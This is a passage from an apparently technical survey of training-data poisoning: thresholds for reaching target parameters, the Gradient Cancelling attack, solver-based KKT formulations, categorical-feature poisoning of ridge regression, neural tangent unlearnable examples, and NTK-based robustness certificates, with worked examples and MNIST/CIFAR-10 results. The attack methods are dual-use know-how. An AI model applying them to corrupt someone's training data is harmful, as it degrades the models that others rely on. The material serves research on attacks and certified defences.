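If the target misclassifies the example, $t$ is negative and the contribution is positive, with no upper limit. If the target classifies it correctly, the contribution is negative, but it never falls below about $-0.278$, which it reaches at $t \approx 1.28$. Let $A$ be the average contribution of the clean examples. If $A$ is positive, the poisoning points have to cancel it, and each can cancel at most 0.278. The number of poisoning points divided by the number of clean ones must therefore be at least

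$$\tau = \frac{A}{0.278}.$$

If $A$ is negative, any share of poison can be enough.

Suppose that 100 clean examples all have $x = 1$ and the label 1, and that the model has one weight and no offset or penalty. A target of $w = -1$ misclassifies them all. Each contributes 0.731, so $\tau$ is 2.63 and the attacker needs 263 points, placed near $-1.28$ with the label 1. A target of $w = -0.1$ misclassifies the same examples, but $\tau$ is only 0.19, so 19 points are enough if they lie near $-12.8$. If the attacker cannot go beyond $-1.28$, they need 88 points for this smaller target. An attacker who only wants errors should therefore prefer small wrong weights, and a limit on the features protects the learner even when the target is still reachable.

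Lu and colleagues tested the threshold on a logistic classifier for a simple two-dimensional data set, using many targets, each with 0% accuracy. The attack lowered the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 0% when the share of poison was above the threshold, but not when it was below.

The result is weaker for models with more than two classes and for neural networks, where exceeding the threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient. For ten classes, the proven threshold is about a quarter of what the two-class formula gives. Lu and colleagues still use the two-class formula in their experiments because it predicted the outcome better, so the thresholds they report there are rules of thumb.

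### Gradient Cancelling

To produce a reachable target, Lu and colleagues refined the KKT attack into one for any differentiable loss, including that of a neural network. Gradient Cancelling minimises the same squared norm as the KKT attack. If $r$ is the training gradient that remains at the target parameters, each point moves by

$$x_c \leftarrow x_c - \eta\left(\frac{\partial \nabla_w \ell}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top} r.$$

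The mixed derivatives are the same as in the implicit gradient, but there is no Hessian. The parameters stay at the target throughout, so the attacker never retrains. In the ridge example with a target of zero, the mixed derivative is 1 and $r = x_c - 5$. With a step size of 0.5, a point that starts at 1 moves to 3, then 4, then 4.5, and converges to 5.

Gradient matching aligns only the direction of two gradients, but Gradient Cancelling also has to match their size. Otherwise the gradients don't fully cancel, and the target parameters are not a stationary point.

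The attacker still needs a good target. Lu and colleagues took theirs from an attack that overwrites a network's parameters directly, within a limit on the relative size of the change. Changing the parameters by 50% in this way lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST from 99% to 73%. The poisoning attack TGDA changed the same network's parameters by 74% but lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size.

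The table below gives the loss of test accuracy on MNIST, in percentage points, after retraining from scratch. The shares of poison are relative to the clean data, so 100% means as many poisoning points as clean examples:

| Victim | Target model | Threshold | Gradient Cancelling, 3% | 10% | 100% | TGDA, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | 70.9 | 115% | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
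| fully connected network | 20.0 | 248% | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 1.5 |
| convolutional network | 24.8 | 98% | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 1.1 |

With 3% poison, Gradient Cancelling did four to nine times as much damage as TGDA. The table also shows that an attacker with too little poison to reach the exact target can still do nearly as much damage. On logistic regression, 10% poison is less than a tenth of the threshold for reaching the target, yet it caused 90% of the target's damage.

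These points did not have to be valid images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the pixels to the range of the clean data, the loss at 3% fell from about 23 points to 11 for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' explanation for why their result on CIFAR-10 was much weaker than the 13.7-point loss Lu and colleagues had reported. But clipping only about halved the damage on MNIST, so it may not explain the whole difference.

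### When training does not end at the target

For a strictly convex loss, a stationary target is the only minimum, so the learner must end there if it trains for long enough. For a neural network, Lu and colleagues require only that the gradient of the loss be zero at the target, not that the target minimise the loss. They note that one could also require a certain curvature or stability.

At $x = 0$, the earlier loss $\frac14w^4 - \frac12w^2 - xw$ is stationary at $w = 0$, but this point is a local maximum. An attacker who chose it as the target would fail, because a learner that starts at 0.1 ends at 1. Even if the target is the minimum at $w = 1$, a learner that starts at $-0.1$ ends at $-1$. The attacker therefore has to check the curvature at the target and know roughly where training starts.

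If the gradient at the target is small but not zero, it causes a further error, which is larger along flat directions. In the ridge example, a point at 4.5 leaves a gradient of $-0.5$ at the target, and the trained slope is still only 0.02. But in a deep network, the trained parameters may still be far from the target even when most of the gradient is cancelled.

In the experiments, networks retrained with a share of poison equal to the threshold had losses within about two points of the targets' on every data set. They were therefore about as inaccurate as the targets, but this does not prove that their parameters were similar.

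### Giving the conditions to a solver

The attacker can also leave the target open and give the whole problem to an optimisation solver. The poisoning data and the parameters are then both variables, linked by the KKT conditions as constraints. A local solver changes both at once and need not satisfy the conditions until it finishes. A global solver can in principle also prove that no better attack exists, which no gradient method can do.

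Complementary slackness is the awkward part. In the earlier example, a learner minimises $(w-x)^2$ subject to $w \le 2$, which gives the condition $\lambda(w-2) = 0$. Either the multiplier is zero or the constraint binds. A variable $z$ that can only be 0 or 1 expresses this choice through two linear constraints:

$$0 \le \lambda \le Mz, \qquad 0 \le 2 - w \le M(1 - z).$$

The second constraint forces $w = 2$ when $z = 1$, and the first forces $\lambda = 0$ when $z = 0$. The constant $M$ must be at least as large as any value that $\lambda$ or $2 - w$ can take. With $x$ between 0 and 5, $M = 6$ is enough. A smaller value could exclude valid solutions, and a much larger one makes the solver's estimates less precise. The constraints still work at $x = 2$, where the implicit derivative does not exist, because both values of $z$ are allowed there.

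An SVM needs two such variables per training example, one for the limit $\alpha_i \ge 0$ and one for $\alpha_i \le C$. Together they mark the example as a reserve point, a margin vector or an error vector, so there are up to $3^{100}$ (about $5 \times 10^{47}$) ways to sort 100 training images. To avoid trying them all, a solver lets the binary variables take fractional values, which gives an upper bound on the damage. It then fixes some of the variables at 0 or 1 and discards any branch whose bound is below the best attack found so far. The search can still take exponentially long.

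### Poisoning categories

Binary variables are also useful when the data are discrete. A house-price model may encode the neighbourhood as a set of 0-or-1 features, one for each neighbourhood, with exactly one equal to 1. Earlier attacks on regression either treated such features as ordinary numbers and rounded them, or left them unchanged. *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) made the choice of category part of the optimisation.

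Ridge regression has no constraints, so its KKT conditions are just the stationarity condition, with no complementary slackness. The binary variables only encode the categories. The problem is hard because the stationarity condition multiplies variables together. In the one-parameter example it contains $w x_c^2$, a weight times a squared feature. A global solver has to enclose such products between simpler functions, and to do that it needs bounds on every variable. The learner puts no bounds on the weights, so they have to be added.

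Guedes-Ayala and colleagues derive limits on the weights from the singular values of the clean data, but as printed, these limits are not always valid. If a model's only feature is zero in every clean example, the limits force its weight to be zero, although a single poisoning point with a nonzero value can change the weight. This could affect a claim of global optimality, but retraining can still confirm the damage from any poison the solver finds.

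With the exact approach, Gurobi, a commercial solver, found a proven optimum only for one poisoning point and at most two features of each type. With up to three points, it made slow progress, and its attacks were no better than those from optimising the numerical features locally. On data sets of the usual size, it did not get past its first step.

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues therefore combined a local solver with a simple rule. The solver first optimises the numerical features in small batches, holding all the other poisoning points fixed. Then, for each poisoning point, the attack tries the category with the largest weight in every categorical feature, which raises the prediction as far as possible, and the category with the smallest weight in every one, which lowers it as far as possible. It keeps whichever set of categories gives the larger error, refits the regression if the attack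 has improved, and then optimises the numerical features again.

They trained on 300 examples and compared the result with an earlier attack that used a local solver for the numerical features only. The errors below are mean squared errors on 500 test examples, averaged over ten runs:

| Data | Poison | Numerical features only | With categories | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| house prices (35 numerical, 19 categorical) | 4% | 0.0118 | 0.0125 | 5.2% |
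| house prices | 20% | 0.0290 | 0.0304 | 4.6% |
| health care (3 numerical, 38 categorical) | 4% | 0.0041 | 0.0042 | 3.6% |
| health care | 20% | 0.0255 | 0.0257 | 1.2% |

The gains are consistent but small, and on the health-care data they are smallest where the attacker has the most control. With weaker regularisation, the gain on house prices rose to between 11% and 31%. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues say they don't know how far their attacks are from the optimum. So although the formulation is exact, the attacks it produces are still local, like those from gradient ascent.

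### Replacing the network with a kernel

No solver can handle the training problem of a deep network, but there is a simpler model of very wide networks. When a layer has a great many neurons, each weight needs to move only slightly during training. The network's output then changes almost linearly with its weights:

$$f(x, w) \approx f(x, w_0) + \nabla_w f(x, w_0)^\top (w - w_0).$$

This is a linear model whose features are the gradients at the starting weights $w_0$. Its behaviour depends only on the dot products of these gradients, which define the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

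$$K(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x, w_0)^\top \nabla_w f(x', w_0).$$

As the width goes to infinity, the kernel stops depending on the random starting weights and stays constant during training. For a squared loss, gradient descent with very small steps then has an explicit result. After training for a time $t$ on the data $X$ with labels $Y$, the average prediction over random starting weights is

$$\bar f(x) = K(x, X)\,K(X, X)^{-1}\bigl(I - e^{-tK(X,X)}\bigr)\,Y.$$

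With a single training example and $K = 1$, the prediction for that example is $(1 - e^{-t})$ times its label, or 63% of it at $t = 1$. The formula therefore allows for a victim who stops training early. It also makes the bilevel problem single-level, because the attacker can differentiate the prediction with respect to the training data without a stationarity condition or a record of the training steps.

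Yuan and Wu (2021) used this in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*. Their attack turns a whole training set into unlearnable examples without changing the labels. Liao and colleagues also made unlearnable examples, but Yuan and Wu's are meant to work against any network. The attack is intended for people who publish photographs and want to stop others from training on them. These people do not know which network a stranger will use, so an approximation that covers many wide networks is attractive.

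Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, compared this attack with seven others on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet50 normally on each protected data set, and a VGG19 with adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed inputs. They also fitted a logistic regression to the protected images to see how easily a linear model could separate the classes. Five of the attacks gave these accuracies:

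| Protection | ResNet50, test | VGG19 with adversarial training, test | Logistic regression, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| neural tangent attack | 55.3% | 83.4% | 99.8% |
| error-minimising noise | 30.8% | 72.4% | 99.98% |
| synthetic patterns | 47.3% | 85.8% | 100% |
| one-pixel shortcut | 32.2% | 12.2% | 100% |
| error-maximising noise | 76.6% | 85.1% | 76.1% |

For comparison, the logistic regression reached 48% on clean images, and adversarial training on clean images typically gives about 85% test accuracy. The neural tangent attack harms an ordinary network, but adversarial training removes almost all of its effect. The attack is also slow. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite a study in which it took 5.2 hours, while error-maximising noise took about half an hour.

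The neural tangent attack may work because its changes add a pattern to each class that even a linear model can recognise (last column), so a network can learn the pattern and ignore the object in the picture. The one-pixel shortcut adds such a pattern by changing one pixel per class, and it did more damage. Since so crude a pattern is enough, the success of the neural tangent attack is weak evidence that the kernel predicts how a real network responds to its training data. The pattern is less useful for learning from images without labels, and another study in the review found the neural tangent attack ineffective against SimCLR, a method that learns this way.

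Real networks' gradients also change during training, as the networks learn features that suit the data, whereas the kernel stays fixed. The calculation needs a lot of memory too. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the kernel matrix has 2.5 billion entries, which take up 10 GB at four bytes each.

### Bounding every possible attack

A defender can use the same approximation to seek a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a prediction.

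If the learner uses the hinge loss with a squared penalty, the infinitely wide network becomes an SVM with the NTK as its kernel. Its KKT conditions describe every model that poisoning could produce, and binary variables turn complementary slackness into linear constraints. The defender uses a solver to find the lowest score that a test input of class 1 could receive under any permitted poisoning. If this score is positive, no permitted poisoning can change the prediction.

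Suppose that five training examples all have $x = 1$ and the label 1, and that an SVM without an offset uses $C = 0.1$. After an attacker flips $k$ of the labels, every example is still inside the margin or on the wrong side of it, and the trained weight is $0.1\,(5 - 2k)$. A test input at 1 has a score of 0.5 before the attack, 0.3 after one flip, 0.1 after two and $-0.1$ after three, so the prediction is certified against up to two flips, but not three. A defender could check this case by hand. With 100 different examples and up to ten flips, there are about 19 trillion possible sets of labels, and the solver must rule them out without training on each one.

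*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to changes in the features. It studies graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as papers in a citation network. Changing a feature changes many entries of the kernel matrix in a complicated way, so the certificate lets each entry vary separately within an interval. The intervals include every matrix an attacker could produce, which makes a guarantee valid for the kernel machine. They also include matrices that no real attacker could produce, so a failure to certify does not prove that an attack exists.

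*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2025) addresses flipped labels. Flipping a label leaves the kernel unchanged, so the only products left are those of a label and a dual variable. Because a label has just two values, linear constraints can express these products exactly. The certificate is therefore exact for the kernel machine, and when certification fails, the solver has found labels that change the prediction.

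Both methods become hard to apply as the training set grows, since each example adds binary variables. They also certify the kernel machine, not the network. In the five-example case, the lowest score after two flips is 0.1, so the guarantee would also hold for a real network whose scores stayed within 0.05 of the kernel machine's. But the scores would have to stay that close for every poisoned training set the attacker could choose, and comparing the network with the kernel machine on clean data cannot establish this.
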